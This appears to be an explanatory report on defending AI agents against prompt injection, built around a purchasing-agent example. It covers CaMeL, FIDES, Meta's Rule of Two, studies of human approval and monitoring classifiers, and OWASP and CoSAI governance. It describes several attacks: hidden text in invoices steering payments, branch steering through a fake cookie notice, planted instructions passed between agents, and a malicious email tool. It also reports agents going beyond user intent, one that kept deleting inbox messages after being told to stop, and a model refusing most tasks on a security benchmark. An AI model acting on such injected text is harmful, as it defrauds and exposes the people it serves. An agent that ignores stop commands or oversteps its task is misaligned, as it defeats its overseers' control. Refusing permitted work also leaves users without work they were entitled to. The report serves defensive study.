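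Python offers too many ways around the checks. Its built-in `open` function can read any file available to the process, and another standard feature can load a module from a file path. NVIDIA intends the checks to catch errors early and keep generated code from freezing the program. It tells developers to run such agents inside a container, a virtual machine or OpenShell, its own open-source sandbox. OpenShell applies security policies at the system level, where, according to NVIDIA, the agent cannot reach them.

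The announcement of the Open Secure AI Alliance did not include that warning. NVIDIA used it to present NOOA as a way to make agents easier to test, trace, audit and govern. Both descriptions can be true, but a developer who read only the announcement might run generated code without a sandbox.

### Outgoing traffic and separate agents

An agent with unrestricted internet access can leak everything in its sandbox, so companies often limit outgoing traffic (egress) to a list of approved destinations. The purchasing agent's list might contain the contract database, the payment system, the mail server and three carriers' booking sites. The agent could not send a stolen credential directly to any other address, but it could still email it out through the mail server.

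Companies can also separate agents from one another. ASD and its partners recommend different agents for different functions, strict controls on what passes between them, and enclaves that prevent agents from writing to logs. The manufacturer could run the agent that reads email in one virtual machine and the agent that holds the payment credential in another. An attacker who took over the email agent would find no credential there. They could still send messages to the payment agent, so the manufacturer would also have to limit what those messages could trigger.

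### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot a dangerous combination of powers. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

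An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The purchasing agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, opens confidential contracts and makes payments. The company could let it read email only from trusted senders, hide the contracts from it, or have a person approve each payment and outgoing email.

Web requests count as communication too. If an agent puts a confidential price in a web address and requests the page, the site's owner receives the price. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has built itself.

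An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

How much protection the rule gives depends on how a company applies the definitions. Meta accepts an email assistant that reads untrusted messages and private data, as long as it can write only to trusted recipients. If the manufacturer counts its suppliers as trusted recipients, the leak of competitors' prices would comply with the rule. Meta gives no test results, and it warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or users who approve requests blindly.

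### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

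| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Lead the model to pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
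| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while a second model without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify values that the program uses |
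| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files and send them to a stranger.

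A fixed plan gives less protection when its tools are powerful. If an assistant can only search for files and move them, hostile text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend a sandbox for every agent, but they note that an agent analysing a database in a sandbox can still leak confidential records through its answers and charts.

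### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the "dual LLM" and "code, then execute" patterns and adds tags that record where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. For the purchasing agent, the process would go like this:

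1. The manager writes "Pay Supplier 114's latest invoice". A planning model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the invoice and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores the results in variables without showing them to the planning model.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the invoice total, the interpreter sends the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns the fact in a fixed form, such as a number.
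4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer checks the tool, the values passed to it and their tags. It then allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities", but they describe data, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's story about the compiler grant rights.

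Hidden text in the email can still deceive the quarantined model, but that model cannot call the payment tool, and its answer never reaches the planning model. At worst, it can return a false value, and the tags are meant to limit what that value can affect. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email remains untrusted when it reaches the email tool.

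Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software examines every path through the program and can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a certain action. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the program before any tool runs.

### The false invoice under CaMeL

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules blocks a payment if its recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. Whether the rule blocks the purchasing agent's payment depends on where the program gets those two details.

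| Payment | Source of account number | Source of amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice for $6,200 | Email | Email | Blocked |
| Genuine invoice for $6,200, with details from the email | Email | Email | Blocked |
| Genuine invoice for $6,200, with details from company records | Contract | Purchase order | Paid |
| Genuine invoice with a $180 freight surcharge | Contract | Email | Blocked |
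| Genuine invoice from a supplier that has changed banks | Email | Purchase order | Blocked |

The rule restricts a detail based on where it came from, regardless of whether it is true, so it can block genuine invoices as well as false ones. The company can still automate routine payments by having the program take the details from the contract and the purchase order. A false invoice could then, at worst, trigger a payment to the real supplier. A person would still need to handle surcharges and changes of bank.

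For account numbers alone, a check against the contract record would work as well and take much less effort. Tags are more useful for data that can't be checked against a list, such as the text of an email.

Other tasks fail because the agent has to plan before it reads. If the manager writes "Do whatever Supplier 114 needs to release our order", the supplier might reply that it needs a signed form and a deposit. An ordinary agent could read the reply and add both steps, but CaMeL's program can include them only if the planning model predicted them. This limitation is hard to remove without weakening the protection, because text like the supplier's reply should not determine the agent's actions.

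### What the guarantee covers and assumes

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Trusted inputs determine the program and therefore every sequence of tool calls it could make. Untrusted text can affect which branches run, but it cannot add new ones. Unlike a filter, this protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

Attackers can still exploit the choice between branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' programs routinely included a step for closing cookie notices. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice triggered this step and sent the agent to an attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and versions of it got past both extra checks they tried. Similarly, a false delivery notice could trigger a branch in which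 the purchasing agent pays the real supplier too early. Policies on tagged data are harder to apply to screen-based agents, because the same click can do different things on different screens.

The guarantee also assumes that everything the planning model receives is trustworthy. This includes tool descriptions, so a poisoned description of the scheduling tool could still corrupt the program. A stranger's text could do the same if a manager pastes it into her request.

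The interpreter must also track indirect influence. Suppose the program sets a delivery's priority to "urgent" if an email contains a certain word. The word "urgent" comes from the trusted program, but the email determines whether the program uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some such influence. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to catch it.

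*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attacker who sees the full contents of refused requests may learn private data from them. In the paper's model, showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A company should therefore be careful about who can read its error messages.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical gap when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent's program put the summary into a written request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to the coworker and also emailed it to the attacker. Each agent used CaMeL, but the untrusted text was treated as trusted once it passed from one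 agent to the next.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data, which keeps its tags and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that divides the work among several agents. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with no attack, and how often attacks succeeded against agents without CaMeL.

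| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused to do, possibly because it recognised a security benchmark. Putting CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and no attack succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

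These results make a weaker case for CaMeL with new models than with old ones. For GPT-5.5, the benchmark shows a drawback to using CaMeL but no security benefit, because no attack worked even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded, as they have against every leading model in a large public competition. The argument for using CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 therefore rests on CaMeL's design rather than on these attack rates.

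The drop in performance also varies with the type of task. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0% with CaMeL in each agent, and GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the program had started. In others, an agent returned data for the wrong dates or equipment, and the program used it anyway. All these tests ran without policies on tagged data, so a rule like the one on payments could block more tasks.

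Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues report that their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, and about 28% on a single attempt. Because the screen can change in many ways, the average program needed about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which attributes this to the long programs that CaMeL's planning model has to write.

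### Labels in Microsoft's software

Microsoft has built a related design, FIDES, into its Agent Framework, a kit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as experimental. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as more or less confidential. In its simplest setting, the model reads everything, and the software keeps a combined label for what the model has read so far. A tool can be blocked once that label is untrusted or private. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and passes it to a quarantined one.

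Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the main model choose each step as it goes, so it can respond to surprises, but this can use many more tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer tasks, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, and completed a similar share of tasks.

A combined label can also block honest work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that only people who could read all the sources of a text may read the result. Suppose the purchasing agent has read its contracts with suppliers A, B and C. The permitted readers of anything it then writes are:

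{company, A} ∩ {company, B} ∩ {company, C} = {company}

This blocks the email that leaks competitors' prices, but it also blocks an honest request to A for a discount. CaMeL tags individual values, so it would allow that request if the program wrote it using only A's contract. Neither system would automatically allow the sentence "B charges 4% less", although a human negotiator might well use it.

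Someone also has to assign the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper behind FIDES, notes that AgentDojo's data had no explicit labels, and most companies' data probably has none either. Microsoft's software treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it, which is a risky default. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should be treated as untrusted instead.

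### What guidelines ask for

Isolation is already standard advice. ASD and its partners tell organisations to segment their systems, put high-risk agents in separate domains and test agents in sandboxes before deployment. They also suggest human approval for outgoing network traffic. An auditor can check much of this directly, for instance by trying to reach an unapproved address from inside the sandbox.

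The agencies ask for only some of what information-flow control requires. They ask developers to define "explicit control flows" that keep an agent's planning within authorised limits, and to give agents distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A developer could meet both requests with CaMeL or with a much weaker design. The agencies' advice on designing agents does not call for a quarantined model or for labels that follow data from tool to tool.

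The agencies also want agents to consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions. This approach relies on the model's judgement, whereas CaMeL and FIDES use ordinary software for this.

The agencies may have good reason not to prescribe one design. CaMeL is a research system, Microsoft still calls FIDES experimental, and some models complete far fewer tasks with such designs. A guideline could instead require a result, for example that text from outside the company can never determine who receives a payment. An auditor could test this by sending the agent invoices with unfamiliar account numbers.

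A shared standard would make labels more practical, because a label is useful only if the next tool can interpret it. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server, which treats content from public projects as untrusted. Microsoft also plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol.

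## Human approval, monitoring and recovery

A rule that blocks payments based on untrusted data also blocks some genuine invoices, such as one from a supplier that has changed banks, so a person has to handle them. People may also catch harmful payments that pass every rule, such as payments for goods that never arrived. Guidelines therefore ask organisations to have people approve some actions in advance, supervise agents as they work and review the results. But several studies from 2026 found that people approve many harmful requests, so it matters which requests they receive and what information they see.

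### Approval, supervision and review

Under an approval requirement, the harness holds a tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. This can prevent the first harmful payment, but it delays every request it covers. Under supervision, a person or a monitoring program watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Routine work continues without delay, but the supervisor has to react before the harm occurs, which is difficult when a bank transfer takes seconds. Reviewing the agent's actions afterward is too late to stop a payment. It can still reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as twelve invoices just under the $10,000 ceiling.

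A company can also give its staff more time. If the payment system releases the purchasing agent's payments once a day at 5 p.m., a clerk can look through the day's list and cancel a suspicious one before the money moves.

As people get used to an agent, they tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The interruption rates don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections.

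### Sorting the purchasing agent's actions

ASD and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They leave the scale to each organisation. The manufacturing company might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error or abuse | Reversible? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
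| Look up a contract | Low | Low | Nothing to reverse | Log |
| Book a delivery slot | Low | Medium | Yes, by cancelling | Log and weekly review |
| Save a note about a supplier | Medium | Medium | Yes, once somebody notices | Refuse bank details, review other notes |
| Email a supplier | Medium | Medium | No | Approval if the email contains prices |
| Pay $6,200 to the account in the contract, for a matching order | Medium | Low | With difficulty | Daily limit and review before release |
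| Pay $6,200 to a new account | High | High | With difficulty | Approval after a call to the supplier |
| Delete log entries | High | Low | No | Hold until a person approves |

The two payments need different treatment because their expected losses differ. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in 10,000 payments to known accounts is wrong, but one in 20 requests to use a new account is fraudulent. The expected loss on a $6,200 payment is then $0.62 for a known account and $310 for a new one, so a five-minute check that costs $4 in staff time is worthwhile only for the new account. The agencies might still class every payment as high-impact, in which case a person would have to approve the routine ones too.

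The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. If the agent decided, an email that led it to treat a payment as routine would also keep it from asking for approval.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can often undo a change. An agent that sends emails and pays invoices would need approval far more often.

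### The agencies and the coalition disagree

The six agencies want human approval before high-impact actions because a single wrong decision could, for example, delete important data. They advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because security practices, tests and standards for agents are still immature. Until these improve, the agencies say, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

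The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is more worried about relying on people. In announcing its design principles, CoSAI (2025) argues that waiting for approval removes much of the speed that makes agents useful. It adds that too much reliance on human intervention can cause "control fatigue" and turn a safeguard into "security theater", which looks like protection but provides little. CoSAI would rather have people set limits in advance, such as forbidden actions and thresholds that trigger a review, and step in only for high-risk or unusual events.

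CoSAI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026) describes an engineer who wakes at 2 a.m. to find that agents have diagnosed an outage and proposed a code change. The engineer skims the agents' chat channel and approves the change. If one of the agents has been compromised, the summary in that channel may leave out what happened elsewhere. CoSAI still wants people to review code before deployment, but with a review screen that shows where the agent is uncertain.

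The two positions overlap more than the phrase "security theater" suggests. Both groups want a person to approve the most consequential actions, but not every action. CoSAI includes a human in the loop among the controls for an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

The agencies and CoSAI differ on whether the purchasing agent should exist in its present form. It reads confidential contracts and spends money, so it hardly fits the agencies' advice to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CoSAI, however, treats an invoice-processing agent as something to secure, and uses one as the main example in its framework for agents' access. The two also differ on when human oversight should begin. The agencies call it an essential prerequisite, while CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* (2026) places human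 involvement in critical actions in the last of three phases of adoption. A company that followed those phases literally could have an agent making payments before anyone had to approve the large ones.

### How often people approve harmful requests

CoSAI offered no measurements of fatigue in 2025, but researchers and developers have since published some. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe, but the difference suggests that users pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

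Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to argue for a product feature that replaces most prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The drop during long sessions is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

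Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effects clear.

Better approval prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from agents that handled email, documents and procurement. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows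 only the final step doesn't reveal that the file contains more than the totals.

Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
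| The call, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final gain, from moving from a log to a linked explanation, could be due to chance in a study of this size. Even with the best screen, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and that screen took twice as long to use as the simplest one.

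People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40% of the time. Another group first wrote standing rules that set categories of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about under those rules.

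Some of these approvals may reflect real preferences, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. But participants reported a similarly high sense of control in every group, including the one that blocked the least, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking staff whether they feel in control.

Deception by the agent itself is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, they chose a job candidate when one CV contained a hidden note. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack, and technical experts did worse in some scenarios. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check. For the purchasing agent, a prompt could show the account number in the payment request beside the one in the contract,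 rather than the agent's explanation of why they differ.

### One harmful request among a thousand

Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, but at a real company almost all would be legitimate. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 requests a month and one is harmful. A reviewer who performs as well as the volunteers who used the best screen would catch a harmful request 75.8% of the time and wrongly reject 14.2% of legitimate ones. The table compares reviewing all 1,000 requests with reviewing only the 20 with the highest impact, assuming the harmful one is among them.

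| | All 1,000 requests | The 20 highest-impact requests |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 9.2 hours | 11 minutes |
| Chance of catching the harmful request | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Legitimate requests rejected | About 142 | About 3 |
| Share of rejected requests that are harmful | 0.5% | 22% |

When a reviewer sees every request, almost all of their rejections are mistakes. Colleagues will complain about the delays, and the reviewer will probably start approving more requests, including the harmful one. The volunteers had reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were bad. Reviewing only 20 requests avoids much of this, but it fails completely if the company has classed the harmful request as low-risk.

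In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners already vary how closely they monitor an agent depending on the risk they perceive, their trust in the agent, and their time and fatigue. They also care whether they can undo an action, which fits the agencies' use of reversibility.

### Handing routine approvals to software

Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a language model reviews tool calls that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent can then look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

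In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved, but it does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

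Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This approach leaves people with fewer prompts to answer and is close to the agencies' and CoSAI's position on critical actions.

Hossain and colleagues tested software that tracks where each file came from and blocks actions that conflict with the user's original instructions. The software cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both agents used small models, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

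### When a second check adds protection

The agencies call their advice to use overlapping controls "defence in depth". The benefit depends on how often the controls fail together:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose a company uses two checks, and each misses 10% of harmful payments. If their failures are independent, the second also misses 10% of what got past the first, so 1% gets past both. If the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 7% gets past both. If the second misses everything the first missed, 10% gets past both, the same as with one check.

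Anthropic's experiment shows that even people and software overlap somewhat in which dangerous commands they miss, apparently because some commands are hard for both to recognise. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their judgement had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%, rather than to 9.5%.

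Two similar language models could overlap much more in their mistakes. They may have learned from similar data, and if both read the fraudster's email, the same false explanation can mislead both. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. They don't ask for the agents to use different models or different information, so approval by three copies of one model could be enough for a moderate-stakes action.

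Anthropic reduces the overlap by showing the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material its tools returned. Hostile text in a web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a detail in a legitimate source or made it up.

Checks usually combine better when they work in different ways. For the purchasing agent, ordinary software can compare the account number with the contract, and a clerk can phone the supplier about any change. Persuasive wording in an email can't affect the software's comparison, and an error in the contract record won't affect the phone call. But if the clerk takes the phone number from the fraudulent email, the attacker controls both the request and its confirmation.

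### What to log and who may change it

Monitoring software and investigators both depend on good records. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record their software relied on, the software detected fewer violations, and blocking every unclear case reduced the share of legitimate runs that finished to 76.7%.

The agencies ask organisations to log prompts, tool calls, use of memory, decisions and actions, along with changes to identities and privileges. To investigate a false invoice, the manufacturing company would need at least:

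- the email and the contract record that the agent received, and when
- the payment call, with the account number and amount
- the rule or person that allowed the payment, and what the approval screen showed
- any notes that the agent saved to memory as a result
- the bank's confirmation.

The agent must not be able to change these records. Otherwise, a hostile instruction could make it pay a fraudster and then delete the evidence, much as the patching agent in the agencies' example deleted firewall logs. An agent could also overwrite a log by mistake. The harness and the payment system should therefore write the entries to a separate store that the agent's credentials can't modify. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete records before it is carried out. CoSAI also calls for immutable logs, which nobody can alter later.

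An immutable log can still be incomplete or wrong. The malicious email tool postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient after the agent had written the email, so a log of the agent's tool calls would have shown the email without that address. The email provider's records could have shown it. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. This could expose such a mismatch if one of those systems covers the tool's outgoing traffic.

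Complete logs are also large and repetitive, as the agencies acknowledge. They can contain confidential prices, so the company would have to restrict who can read them and remove such details before sharing any logs after an incident.

### Revoking access and undoing changes

The agencies recommend automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unusually. If the purchasing agent normally makes three payments a day and suddenly makes three in a minute, monitoring software can suspend its permission to pay before anybody reads the alert. Staff can then revoke the agent's credentials at the systems that accept them. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

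Revoking an agent's authority should also revoke any authority the agent has passed on. In CoSAI's framework, cancelling one delegation automatically cancels every delegation that depends on it. If the company cancels the purchasing agent's authority, the scheduling agent and the carrier's agent lose the rights they received through it.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that the organisation trusts. The agencies recommend keeping versions of an agent so that staff can restore one that behaved properly. A saved version of the purchasing agent would include its instructions, tools, model and memory. Suppose the agent saved a fraudster's account number in its memory on 3 March and the company discovers this on 7 April. Restoring the memory from 2 March removes the false note, but also five weeks of genuine ones. If the log records which email led to each note, staff can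 delete only the notes that came from the fraudster.

Rolling back the agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. The company can cancel a truck and ask the bank to recover a payment, but it can't make a supplier forget a competitor's prices. It also has to keep paying genuine invoices while it investigates. CoSAI advises organisations to decide in advance whether a failing agent should stop completely or continue with limited functions. The purchasing agent could, for example, keep looking up contracts while a clerk makes the payments by hand.

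## How OWASP, the Coalition for Secure AI and similar groups write guidance

Much of the advice on agents' permissions, isolation and human approval comes from groups not run by governments. OWASP, the nonprofit foundation behind the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, relies heavily on volunteers. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a consortium, a group of organisations that produce shared documents or software under agreed rules. Anyone can help draft either group's documents, but far fewer people have a vote.

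### From proposal to publication

Suppose a security engineer at the manufacturing company wants a guideline to say that an agent should never send money to an account number it found in an email. Someone first has to propose a project that could include this advice, and the group has to accept the project. A working group then drafts the guidance in shared documents or on GitHub. Reviewers comment on the draft, the group publishes a final version, and contributors revise it as the technology changes.

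OWASP's *Project Governance* describes how the foundation's generative AI project takes on new initiatives. An engineer could propose one in one or two pages, including a version of the plan that costs nothing. The core management team aims to review a proposal within four weeks. The team and the project's board then have 72 hours to vote, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. If a suitable initiative already exists, the engineer can join its working group without special qualifications.

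Most later decisions use lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time. Her sentence could therefore enter the draft without a vote. If somebody objected and discussion didn't resolve the objection, the decision would go to the initiative's lead, then the core team and finally the board.

To change guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a contributor signs a contributor agreement and submits the change on GitHub. The coalition's governance rules (CoSAI, 2024), adopted on 21 August 2024 and last updated on 22 October 2025, use lazy consensus for drafts, meaning a draft is approved if no one objects, but require a formal vote on the final version.

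| Stage | OWASP's generative AI project | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Anyone can propose an initiative; the core team and board vote | The governing board creates workstreams; contributors can suggest changes to their scope |
| Drafting | Anyone can join a working group | Anyone can contribute after signing an agreement |
| Time for objections | At least 72 hours | At least seven working days for major changes |
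| Review | Volunteer reviewers, plus an expert board if the lead wants one | Five days for the steering committee and governing board |
| Approval | No separate vote on the finished document | A majority vote of the full steering committee, then three to five days for the governing board to reach consensus |
| Votes for sponsors | None | A steering committee seat for each founding or premier sponsor |

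OWASP gives the people who lead an initiative considerable freedom over its final text. At CoSAI, sponsors have a clear opportunity to stop a document, but a named committee has accepted everything the coalition publishes.

### Who wrote OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025 and its Top 10 for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 contributors, including security researchers, technology vendors and organisations that use agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, put the number in the hundreds. The counts may differ in whether they include people who only commented on the draft.

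An expert review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, then evaluated the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name 11 reviewers, six of whom worked for Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon or the agent-security company Zenity. Under OWASP's rules, such a board is a "sounding board" with no veto, so a NIST employee's participation doesn't make the list NIST guidance.

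In their account of the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention an early public draft and thousands of comments but don't explain how the group chose or ordered the ten entries. The numbering alone isn't enough to conclude that goal hijacking (ASI01) is more dangerous than memory poisoning (ASI06).

### How OWASP treats vendors

OWASP (2024) introduced sponsorship for its generative AI project in November 2024. The first 11 sponsors, mostly security companies, included PromptArmor, which later built the FrontierBreach benchmark. OWASP charges $22,500 to $35,000 a year for gold sponsorship and $7,500 to $15,000 for silver, depending on the company's size and funding. OWASP (2026) announced four more sponsors in September 2026, two at each level.

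The governance rules don't give sponsors a vote. Initiative leads, the core team and the board hold the binding votes. People earn these positions through their work on the project, and vendors' employees can earn them too. Steve Wilson, for example, founded the project's list for language-model applications and is an executive at the security company Exabeam. The rules set no limit on how many positions one company's employees can hold, whereas CoSAI allows each company only one voting seat on its steering committee.

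OWASP's other safeguards don't clearly cover somebody who ranks a risk that their employer's product addresses. Its *Conflict of Interest* policy tells people to declare conflicts and step away from the decisions concerned, but the policy's stated purpose is to protect OWASP in transactions and similar arrangements, so it may not apply to rankings. The *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025) forbids steering the foundation's strategy or contracts in favour of a particular company, but it applies to directors, not to everyone who writes or ranks an entry.

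### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

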